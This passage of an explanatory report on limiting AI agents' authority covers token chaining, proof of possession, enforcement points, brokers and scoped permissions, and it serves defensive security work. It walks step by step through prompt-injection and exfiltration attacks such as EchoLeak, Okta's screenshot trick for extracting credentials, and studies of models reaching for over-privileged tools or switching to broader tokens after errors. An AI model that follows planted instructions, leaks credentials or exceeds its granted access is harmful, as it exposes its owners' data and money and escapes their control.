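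2. The main agent has an invoice for 32 euros and gives it to the sub-agent. It adds the condition c₂, "at most 32 euros", and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). The sub-agent receives the identifier, both conditions and s₂, but not s₁.

When the sub-agent asks to pay, the bank starts from K and recomputes the chain. If the result matches s₂, the bank checks that the payment meets both conditions.

A hijacked sub-agent cannot remove the 32-euro limit or change it to 50, because either change requires s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂. It can add a third condition, "at most 5,000 euros", and compute a valid signature for it, but the limit stays at 32 euros because the bank requires a payment to meet every condition.

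Macaroons also remove the need to compare two grants, because an added condition can only rule requests out. For this to work, the bank has to refuse any macaroon that contains a condition it cannot interpret. If it skipped such conditions, the main agent could add a limit that had no effect.

The chain protects the bank from the sub-agent but not from the main agent, which can pass on its 50-euro macaroon without adding anything. The sub-agent could also find s₁ if it can read the main agent's memory or files. If the main agent gives three sub-agents a 32-euro macaroon each, they can spend 96 euros in total unless the bank keeps a running total for grant 417.

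### Binding a token to its holder

Ordinary access tokens and basic macaroons are bearer tokens, which means anyone who copies one can use it. A service can make stolen tokens useless by binding each token to a cryptographic key that only its intended holder has.

RFC 8705, an IETF standard from 2020, ties the token to a certificate. The application must prove it holds the certificate's private key when it opens an encrypted connection to the service. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes an alternative that works above the connection level, which makes it more practical for browser applications.

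Under DPoP, the application has a private key and a matching public key. It signs its request for a token with the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The application attaches a new signed proof to every request it makes with the token. The proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier, and a hash of the token. The payment server verifies the signature and checks that the key matches the one tied to the token. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the proof because that requires the private key.

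This protection does not work if the holder is compromised. Fett and colleagues note that hostile code running inside the application can use the application's key to sign its own requests. They think there is most likely no feasible defence against this at DPoP's level, apart from keeping hostile code out. The code could also sign proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker along with the token. The server can prevent this by choosing a recent, unpredictable value and requiring each proof to include it.

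A hijacked agent is in much the same position as the hostile code. If the model generates a payment request, the application attaches the token and signs the proof as usual. The proof shows that the request came from the right application, but not whether the café owner wanted the payment. In the GitHub attack, the agent used its own token to publish the private data, so binding the token would not have prevented the attack.

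### Checking each call outside the model

The café owner could tell her agent never to pay more than 50 euros, but that limit lasts only as long as the model follows it. Surapani and colleagues want the decision to take place at each tool call, in an enforcement point between the model and the tool. An enforcement point is software outside the model that allows or refuses the call. For the supplier's payment, it would check that:

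- the token is genuine, has not expired, and is meant for this payment server;
- the sender has the key tied to the token;
- the payee's account number matches the one in the grant;
- this payment and any earlier ones add up to no more than 50 euros.

None of these checks requires software to interpret the invoice. Hidden text in an invoice may cause the model to request 5,000 euros, but it doesn't affect the check that compares that amount with the grant's 50-euro limit.

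The bank's payment server can enforce the grant, but the café owner may also want an enforcement point under her own control, because many services do not offer tokens as narrow as the job requires. PocketOS, for example, could have routed the agent's requests through a program that forwarded domain changes to Railway and refused deletions. This would work only if the program held the Railway token and the agent had no copy, because an agent with a copy could call Railway directly.

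Surapani and colleagues argue that checking permissions is only half of the decision, and that the enforcement point should know both who passed authority to whom and where the content that prompted the action came from. Suppose the agent reads in an email that a supplier has moved to a new bank. The owner may have authorized payments to the supplier, but the email's sender had no right to choose the account. OAuth and macaroons record who passed on authority, but not where the content came from. If the owner's grant specifies the old account number, the payment server will refuse the new one even without knowing the source. If the grant allows any account in the supplier's name, the server may accept the new one, which is one of the harms that narrow access can still allow.

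### Okta's attempts to extract credentials

A model that holds credentials also has to keep them secret. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, tested how well agents do this. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes Okta's experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through messaging apps such as Telegram. The researchers ran OpenClaw with several language models.

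One test used a website for an imaginary pie business, with a form that asked for an email address and other routine details. The agent's only instruction was to fill in the form. It put all its stored credentials, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, into the email field. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model whose developers had left out the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream models.

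The researchers also got credentials from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account and that the agent had full access to the user's computer. The attack took several steps:

1. The attacker asked the agent to retrieve a token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token in a terminal window on the computer.
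2. The attacker reset the agent, which lost its record of having displayed the token.
3. The attacker asked for a screenshot of the desktop and had the agent post it in the chat. The token was visible in the picture.

None of the three requests was for the agent to send a token to anyone. In a separate test, an agent posted a Gmail account's refresh token in a Telegram chat when asked. It then correctly warned that posting the token there was unsafe and that the user should revoke it.

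The models did refuse some requests. Kirk and Daly say that agents based on Claude often noticed suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. One agent acknowledged that it had live credentials but refused to write code that would expose them. Another became so suspicious that it wouldn't explain how it stored a session token, even though that information was public. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk says that an attacker has to work "long and slow" to trick an agent.

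Okta's tests show that agents can disclose credentials but not how likely they are to do so, because Okta does not report how many attempts it made or how often they succeeded. The screenshot attack also starts from a serious breach, in which the attacker already controls the agent's chat and the agent can use the whole computer. Okta has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need to control agents' access, but that conclusion does not depend on a high success rate. As Kirk and Daly write, "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given," and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one disclosure.

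### Keeping the credential away from the agent

An agent can sometimes still read a secret that has been moved from a settings file to a password store. In another of Okta's tests, an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a Wi-Fi password from Keychain, the Mac's built-in password store, and sent it to the attacker. Keychain normally prompts the user before releasing a password, but this user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some items. A password store protects a secret from the agent only if a separate program retrieves and uses the secret without passing it to the agent.

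The proxy that Anthropic built for its hosted agents works this way. Such a proxy still must identify the agent making each request, and might do so with a weaker credential that works only at the proxy. An attacker who steals this credential can use whatever the proxy offers that agent, but cannot use the underlying token elsewhere. If the proxy binds the credential to the agent's machine, a stolen copy will not work on another machine.

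Hiding the token does not stop an attacker from giving the agent orders. In Okta's Telegram scenario, the attacker could have asked the agent to forward the user's mail, and a proxy that adds the mail token to every request would have let the agent do it, so the proxy has to check each request against the agent's grant before adding the token. The proxy also becomes a valuable target, since it may hold the credentials of every agent in a company.

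SC Media, another trade publication, writes that companies cannot rely on a model's restraint, but that an agent with very tight restrictions may be unable to do its job. It recommends giving each agent a separate identity and short-lived credentials that are released only when a task needs them.

### Four frameworks against eight requirements

Most developers build agents with a framework, which is ready-made software that runs the agent's loop and connects its tools. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines what these frameworks do to limit an agent's authority. Both authors work at VotalAI, which sells a security product for agents. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it was given. Any system that lets the model decide what it may do fails this test, because "a hijacked model grants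 access."

The paper defines eight requirements and applies them to the default settings of three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and to the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as of July 2026.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Every permission traces back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow permissions | No | No |
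| A token works only for its intended holder | No | Partly |
| Credentials are short-lived | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly or no |
| Withdrawing a permission takes effect promptly everywhere | No | Partly or no |
| A tamper-evident log links each action to its delegation | No | No or partly |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly |

The MCP ratings in three rows are uncertain because two tables in the paper give different ratings, which the paper does not explain. Dantuluri and Sundi describe their ratings of standards as their own reading and invite others to check them.

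The evidence also differs by framework. For LangGraph, the paper reports a test in which a scripted agent made calls outside its task and the framework carried them out. For CrewAI and AutoGen, it relies only on inspection of the code that runs tools. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so a row of "No" means that developers have to add the checks themselves, and an agent built with LangGraph may still include them. A separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, cited in the paper, found that LangGraph and two other toolkits do not by default check a call's values, such as the payee and the amount, before running it.

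MCP does better because its authorization rules build on OAuth. Applications must use resource indicators, so a token for one tool server does not work at another. The tool server checks the token itself, outside the client's model. But the rules do not require an agent to narrow its permissions when it passes work to another agent, and they provide no record of the chain of agents the work passed through.

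Authorization is optional in MCP, and many servers omit it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 tool servers on the internet, more than 40% of which offered their tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that no single standard meets all eight requirements. Token exchange records who acts for whom, macaroons narrow permissions, and DPoP binds a token to its holder. They found no standard that combines these functions at each handover between agents, so they built a program that does.

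### 8,100 actions with a shared token, 1.5 with a broker

A program called a broker sits between the agents and their tools. When one agent delegates a task to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only that task and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token, the sender and the conditions without consulting a model. It also logs each call.

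Dantuluri and Sundi first compared the broker with a simple system of their own in which all the agents shared one broad token and the model decided what to do. They tried four attacks on each:

- tricking an agent into misusing authority it legitimately held;
- stealing a token and using it elsewhere;
- getting an agent to acquire or use permissions beyond its task;
- taking over a sub-agent that had more access than it needed.

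All four attacks worked against the shared token and none worked against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a condition from a token, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In one further test, as the authors expected, an attacker who could present the victim's machine identity as well as the stolen token could use the token.

They then simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. A compromised sub-agent with the shared token could reach all 8,100 in every case. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average.

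That ratio largely follows from the set-up. The shared token permitted everything, so the sub-agent's reach equalled the size of the environment. The broker permitted only the delegated task, so the average of 1.5 is the average task size in the simulation, and it would have been 300 if each task had covered 300 actions. The simulation usefully confirms that the program enforces its rules, but it does not measure how much access real agents need.

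Dantuluri and Sundi emphasize the ratio less than the fact that the broker's limit does not depend on the size of the environment. If a company's tool and resource combinations doubled to 16,200, a sub-agent with the shared token could reach twice as many, while one behind the broker could still reach 1.5. This also follows from the design, but it is a good reason to choose it, because the benefit grows as a company connects more services.

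The comparison leaves out the options in between. In the GitHub example, a fine-grained token cut the number of pairs from 2,400 to at most 24 without a broker. A company that already uses these tokens would gain much less from a broker than the simulation suggests.

The claim that the broker blocks the first attack is also too broad. The paper defines that attack as using an authorized agent in a way nobody intended. The broker checks only signatures, senders, withdrawn permissions and conditions, so it cannot detect an unwanted use that meets all the conditions. It can block such an attack only when the attacker wants something outside the delegated task. If the café's sub-agent may pay the supplier 32 euros, a hijacker can make it pay 32 euros for an invoice that the owner disputes.

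The check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, although a broker on another machine would add network time. VotalAI's commercial product takes around 190 milliseconds to screen a request with a guardrail model, which looks for harmful content. Speed is therefore a weak reason to leave the decision to the model. The main burdens are running the broker and working out what each task needs.

VotalAI has not released the program, so outside researchers cannot rerun the tests on it. The tests used no live model, and the authors have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined. They acknowledge that a working system would have to translate each real tool call into the simple actions the broker checks. This is easy for a payment with an amount and a payee, but much harder for a tool that runs commands on a computer. If the broker treated "run a command" as one permitted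 action, an agent with that permission could search the disk for other tokens. If it found one like PocketOS's, it could call Railway directly and bypass the broker.

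## How the scope is chosen and what narrowness costs

A broker can enforce a grant exactly, but somebody has to decide what the grant contains, usually before anyone knows what the task will need. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list contained in one of her emails. At first the agent only needs to find that email. But the list asks for a summary of her recent mail to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now also needs to read other emails and post messages. One of those emails contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker.

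If the user had fixed the scope at the start, she might have left out Slack, and the agent could not have finished the task. Or she might have allowed everything a to-do list could require, including sending mail, and the injection could have worked. Widening the scope during the task is also difficult, because the to-do list and the injection both reach the agent as text in an email, and following either one requires permissions the agent does not yet have.

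### One fixed role per agent

The simplest approach is to give each agent a fixed role at setup. This suits an agent with one repetitive job. A general-purpose agent, such as the coding assistant on GitHub, needs a role that covers all of its tasks, so the role grants more access than any one task needs.

People also leave permissions too wide when narrowing them would be fairly easy. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues in which 99.8% of GitHub workflows had excess privileges. A workflow is a script that runs the same steps each time, such as testing new code, so its author can work out in advance which permissions it needs. The study is good evidence that authors rarely do this, but it did not cover agents, and the percentage does not show whether a typical workflow had one excess permission or fifty.

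### Approval by the user

Instead of fixing the scope in advance, a system can ask the user as the work proceeds. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe how often existing products do so:

- Claude asks before every tool call when a user connects it to a custom tool server.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs low-risk operations automatically and asks about high-risk ones, such as network access.
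- ChatGPT and Claude ask once when a user connects a service such as Gmail, then use the approved permissions without asking again.
- Agents that people build with their own tools may not ask at all.

Asking the user before every call lets her stop a harmful one, but the constant interruptions lead to decision fatigue, in which people stop weighing each request. Asking once avoids the fatigue but creates another fixed role. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol recommends a middle course, in which the agent starts with minimal permissions and requests more when it needs them.

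Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure when they argue that users will probably approve broad increases in access to get their work done. Users refused only about one in 14 requests, so the prompts seldom changed what the agent did. But if 93% of the requests were sensible, a user who read each one carefully would have approved the same share. A test of approval fatigue would have to include harmful requests and count how many of them users approved. The figure also comes from a post about a way to skip permission prompts, so Anthropic had a reason to stress how little they achieve.

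### Policies written for each task

Progent reduces the number of decisions by having a language model write a policy for each task. The policy is a list of rules about tools and their inputs, such as one that lets the agent post on Slack only to the user's own account. An enforcement point refuses any call that no rule allows.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. As results come in, the model proposes updates. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one refused. Updates that would do so need approval, and the rest take effect automatically. In the mailbox example, adding Slack needs approval, while limiting Slack to the user's own account does not. If the injection leads the model to propose permission to send mail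 as well, the user can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, travel and office tasks and attackers plant instructions in the data. They used GPT-4o to run the agent and to write the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that Progent largely preserved the agent's success on legitimate tasks.

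In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore measures how often GPT-4o wrote a policy that an attacker could exploit, not the effect of the approval step. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, which suggests that a reviewer would have little to do, but this percentage does not measure how many prompts a user would see per task.

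GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was easier to mislead than some of the other models in the study. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. A policy prevents fewer attacks when the model already resists most of them, but Progent still stopped over 90% of the rest.

MiniScope calculates which permissions an agent needs instead of relying on a language model to choose them. It groups an application's operations by OAuth scope and treats a group that allows more operations as broader. When the agent submits its plan, MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions that covers it and asks the user for any not yet granted. Zhu and colleagues compared this calculation with the choices of language models, using artificial requests for ten real applications. Proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and open-source models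 20–34%.

MiniScope added at most 7% to the time an agent took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user, and the upper end still means many interruptions. MiniScope also does not stop a hijacked agent from making additional calls under a permission the user has already granted.

The smallest set of permissions may not be unique either. Suppose one permission lets an agent read every event in a calendar, and another lets it read and edit a single event. Either would let the agent check when that event starts, but neither includes everything the other allows. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope chooses between such permissions by assigning costs, and that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the result is unique. Whoever sets the costs decides whether to risk exposing the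 whole calendar or having one event altered.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes an even narrower scope, called PAuth, in which the user's request serves as the authorization. PAuth authorizes each operation together with its inputs, and no permission remains after the task. If the café owner asks her agent to pay the supplier 32 euros, the agent can make that payment and no other, and she does not have to approve a separate list of permissions. This works when the request specifies what to do. If she asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, the details come from the email, so the system would again have to decide how far to trust it.

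### A separate policy for each agent

A policy for a whole task must allow everything any step requires. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe a coding task in which one sub-agent, the runner, tests a program and another, the patcher, edits its source code. An attacker plants a note in the test output saying that a signing key has changed and telling the reader to replace it in the source code with a key the attacker controls, which could then be used to forge login tokens. The patcher needs permission to edit source code, so a policy for the whole task also lets the runner make the change.

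The CapScope system gives that permission only to the patcher. A language model first predicts which permissions the task will need, based on the user's request and the names of the project's files but not their contents. This prediction sets a limit that nothing the agents read later can raise. When the main agent delegates a step, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, and CapScope grants only those within the limit.

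Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements in May 2026, using the model Qwen3.5-flash. For each arrangement, they ran 75 repairs across five small Python programs and planted an instruction in every run.

| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Successful repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
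| One policy for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with a policy for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped, because the planted instructions were for ordinary actions such as writing to a project file. Dividing the permissions among the agents stopped 30 of the 33 attacks that succeeded under the task-wide policy, without further reducing the number of repairs. The model still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs.

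CapScope failed to complete seven repairs, but only two of those failures came from a scope that was too narrow. In both, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit, but the work never passed to an agent that could make it. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time. The average time was long partly because agents often repeated requests that CapScope had refused. In normal use, a person could stop this by rejecting the first request.

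### Temporary elevation

Companies often give administrators extra permissions for a limited time, either automatically or after approval. They can do the same for agents. GitHub, for example, can issue an application a token that expires after an hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. An agent using such a token can have write access for a task and lose it when the token expires, even if nobody revokes it.

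A token with a fixed expiry time stays valid even if conditions change before it expires. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers a trading agent that its owner has evaluated only under normal market conditions. If the market becomes severely disrupted, the evaluation no longer justifies the agent's permissions, even though the agent and its token are unchanged. Shajari's system would then lower the agent's trading limits or require a person's approval. It would also reject an order the agent had queued under the old limits. Shajari tested the system's rules with a simulated broker, which shows that the software can apply them but does not measure how much harm they would prevent.

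### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which charges an agent for temporary permissions. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions, and its owner sets an envelope, the most access the agent can obtain without a policy change. Anything above the baseline comes as a lease with an expiry time, which the agent pays for by the minute from a budget that refills slowly. The agent loses the extra permissions automatically when the lease ends or the budget runs out, and it can give them up early to conserve its budget.

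The basic cost per minute is:

**cost rate = s × (sum of the weights of the additional permissions)**

The weights are again 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a combination of permissions that the organization's security team has forbidden. Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. With *s* at 1.5, reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to write brings the agent closer to a forbidden combination and raises *s* to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute.

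In the paper's example, the agent first reads for six minutes, which costs 9 units. It then requests write access, and a surcharge for repeated requests raises the rate to 14 units per minute. After six more minutes, it has fixed the build and returns both permissions. The total is 9 + 84 = 93 units. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units.

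About two thirds of that saving comes from returning the permissions early. If the agent had requested both at the start and returned them after the same 12 minutes, the total would have been 144 units. The other 51 units of the saving come from reading first.

The same budget limits a hijacked agent. In a second example, an agent requests read access to one private repository after another, and the rate charged against the budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. The budget cannot cover the ninth repository, so the system sends the owner a single request covering 22 repositories. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to the first eight. By then it has had access to each of them for at least 11 minutes, more than enough time to copy the contents. A separate rule on combinations stops the agent from publishing them.

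Nobody has tested the complete scheme. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate it and warn against treating their simulation as evidence. They also acknowledge that a hijacked agent could use up the whole budget to block legitimate work. Earlier schemes of this kind charged employees for access and relied on their self-interest, including their wish to avoid an audit. A language model has no such reason to save its budget, so the scheme's benefit beyond a simple limit depends on whether models will choose permissions that use less of the budget when shown how much each one uses.

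### When models choose the more powerful tool

When broader access carries no penalty, many models choose more than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could complete it, but three of them had broader access or bypassed safeguards. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal HR system or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each of the three ordinary tools failed with a temporary error.

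Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of the tasks before trying all the ordinary tools. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. No attacker was involved, and every model had permission to use all six tools.

The temporary errors account for much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 started with a more powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after a single ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The agent at PocketOS likewise turned to a broader token after it met an obstacle. The 30% figure measures how models react when ordinary tools fail, so it probably overstates how often they overreach when everything works.

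Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably reduce overreach. Yang and colleagues found that it made one small model slightly less likely to overreach and another more likely. Training models specifically to choose less powerful tools worked better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of overreach to 27%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a cheaper remedy on the same 544 tasks. In October 2026, they ran eight models and added each tool's type of access and a cost from 1 to 10 to its description. They also tried an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. Nothing enforced either one. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most at finishing tasks without a powerful tool, were:

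| What the model saw | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Costs | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Costs and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Showing the model the costs halved the rate of early use but hardly changed how often it eventually used a powerful tool. It usually tried all three ordinary tools, got an error each time, and then used a powerful one, even though retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the model to retry. With both the costs and the instruction, the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of the tasks.

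This test covered only one part of elastic least privilege, since the models had no budget to run out of and could not return a permission. It suggests that visible costs can improve a model's choices, but that the owner still has to enforce a limit. Parkinson and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

### The case for broad access

An agent with broad access can finish tasks that nobody planned for, which is much of the reason for using one. The user with the to-do list wants the work done and may not want to decide whether each item justifies another permission. Some legitimate tasks also look like attacks. A developer moving private code into a public repository needs the same combination of permissions as a thief, and elastic least privilege would block the move without a special exception.

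Narrow access also takes work to set up. Zhu and colleagues note that writing a correct policy requires considerable expertise, and that policies written in advance often don't fit what an agent ends up doing. A small company may not have anyone who can write them. Too much caution, whether it comes from the policy or the model, can also leave tasks unfinished. In the test of visible costs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never overreached, but with ordinary descriptions it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually gave up after each ordinary tool had failed once.

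Companies also give employees more access than they need, usually without serious harm. Shajari attributes this to other restraints on employees, such as professional judgment, supervision, and the risk of losing their jobs. An agent has no career to risk, and its owner cannot assume that it will recognize when a permitted action would be inappropriate. The comparison with employees therefore supports broad access for agents only where something else, such as review by a colleague, replaces those restraints.

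The value of a narrow scope depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Bouras and colleagues planted an attack in every run, and CapScope prevented 44 attacks in 75 runs but lost four repairs. Suppose attackers target only one repair in 1,000, and CapScope loses repairs at the same rate when there is no attack. In 75,000 repairs, it would prevent 44 attacks and lose 4,000 repairs, or about 91 repairs for each attack prevented.

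This estimate is rough, because a difference of four repairs in 75 could be chance, and some of the failures might not occur without an attack. But 91 failed repairs, each of which a developer can redo, would be well worth accepting to keep an attacker's key out of a login system. If narrow access protects only a disposable copy of the code that the owner can restore in a minute, that many failures would be hard to justify, and an agent with broad access may well be the better choice.

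## Harm an agent can do within its scope

A compromised agent can do harm even when its scope fits its task exactly. Suppose a user asks her agent to tell a client that a meeting has moved, and the grant permits one email, to that client, today. The mail service can check all three conditions, but not whether the email says what the user wanted. A hijacked agent could use its one email to accept the client's latest price or to attach an unfinished contract. The user could prevent this by putting the exact text in the grant, but then she would have to write the email herself.

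*ToolFence* (2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks in which an agent calls a tool it is allowed to use, but with a value the attacker chose, such as a different recipient or amount. Some of these values are easy to limit, but others, such as the wording of an email, are not.

### Refunds of up to 50 euros

An online shop has a support agent that can refund up to 50 euros at a time. A customer's message contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to issue as many refunds as it can. The payment service checks each refund separately, so the 50-euro limit does not cap the total refunded.

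Suppose the agent can issue two refunds a minute and nobody looks at the account from eight in the evening until eight in the morning. The most the shop can lose in those 12 hours depends on its other limits:

| Limits in force | Largest possible loss overnight |
|---|---|
| 50 euros per refund | 2 × 60 × 12 × 50 = 72,000 euros |
| The same, and 10 refunds an hour | 10 × 12 × 50 = 6,000 euros |
| The same, and 600 euros in any 24 hours | 600 euros |

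With only a limit on each refund, the possible loss keeps growing until someone notices. An hourly limit only slows that growth, because an attacker can wait. The limit on total refunds caps the loss at 600 euros a day, however fast the agent works and however it divides the money among refunds.

The limit works only if the total includes every refund, though. If the counter resets at midnight, the agent can refund 600 euros just before and another 600 just after, or 1,200 euros in one night. If the shop runs five copies of the agent and each has its own counter, together they can refund 3,000 euros. The agent can also exceed the limit if it has already refunded 580 euros and sends two requests for 20 euros at the same moment. A payment service that checks both requests before recording either refund will approve both, so it has to check and record each refund in a single step.

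Choosing a daily refund limit is harder than enforcing it. If the shop normally refunds 400 euros a day, a limit of 600 lets a careful thief take 200 euros a day without exceeding it, or 6,000 euros in a 30-day month. A lower limit would reduce this loss but stop legitimate refunds on a busy day. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can use up the 600 euros each morning, and honest customers will have to wait for a person to help them.

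The shop can reduce the incentive to steal by limiting who receives the money. If refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, and can't exceed the order's price, a thief has to buy something first and can at best get it for free. The shop can still lose 600 euros a day if someone makes the agent refund other customers.

### EchoLeak

Totals work for money because a service can add up refunds. They do little to protect secrets, since a single email can contain a whole customer list and the attacker needs only one copy. An agent can also leak information without a tool for sending anything, as researchers at the security company Aim Labs showed with an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's questions using her email, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how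 the attack worked:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions in the email seem to address her and never mention an AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections misses them.
2. The email repeats the instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. This makes Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it when she asks about one of those subjects.
3. She asks Copilot such a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, and the model receives both as text.
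4. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in front of it and writes this into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but it overlooks a less common way of writing them.
5. Her browser tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears. The Copilot page accepts images only from a list of approved domains, so the attacker has chosen an address at Microsoft Teams, which is on the list. The Teams service then fetches the attacker's own address, and the secret arrives at the attacker's server.

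The employee doesn't have to click on anything. The email also tells its "recipient" not to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, so Copilot doesn't list it as a source.

Copilot had permission to read everything it read, because it was answering an employee who could read the same material. The failure was in where the answer could go. Microsoft checked the destination twice, first when Copilot removed outside links and again when the browser applied the list of allowed domains. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) is therefore slightly too simple in saying that nobody checked it. The second check approved the Teams address without establishing who would finally receive the data.

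An owner who listed Copilot's operations in this attack would have found only reads. The data left through the chat window, which could display images. A scope that limits access to mail and files does not restrict image display.

Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished its patch in May. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* adds that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said that it was fully mitigated and that customers did not need to act. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. His company sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's rating supports his view that the flaw was serious.

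Microsoft (2025) describes its defences in general, without mentioning EchoLeak. It says that it does not rely on blocking every prompt injection, and that it also closes known routes for stolen data, such as images and certain untrusted links, so that a successful injection does no damage. This works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, but somebody has to find each route first. In June 2026, Taler (2026) reported another way to steal emails and meeting details from Copilot in *SearchLeak*. According to The Next Web, the attack combined three bugs and needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated this flaw too.

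### Limiting where the output can go

Data can leak through link previews as well as through images and links. In another case Kolhe describes, an agent posted a link in Slack with private data in the web address. Slack fetches linked pages to show a preview, so it sent the data to the attacker without anyone clicking.

An attacker may be able to steal data without choosing the content of a message. Microsoft notes that a hijacked agent can leak one bit by calling or not calling a tool, if the attacker can observe the effect. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so 20 of these choices could reveal it. No practical list of approved recipients rules this out completely, though leaking data this way is far slower than sending a file.

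Letting the agent send data only to approved recipients would have stopped the simple version of the invoice theft, in which the agent forwards mail to an unknown address. But the list of approved recipients has to be kept up to date. Kolhe reports that Salesforce's agent product trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought the domain for $5, which gave them an approved destination for stolen customer data.

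Agents can also disclose secrets to approved recipients without an attacker being involved. Kolhe takes an example from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in. A finance director connects an agent to a Slack channel, where it works with her permissions. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's salary budget, and the agent replies with spreadsheets that include the chief executive's pay. Both permission checks succeed because the director is allowed to read these files and the agent is allowed to post in the channel.

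Kolhe proposes checking who can see the channel and letting the agent retrieve only what all of them may read. He works on products for this purpose at Okta, but the rule follows from the problem. The rule makes the agent less useful in large channels, because one new member with few permissions can limit the answers everyone gets. If people who join later can read old messages, a check made when the agent answers won't cover them.

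### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

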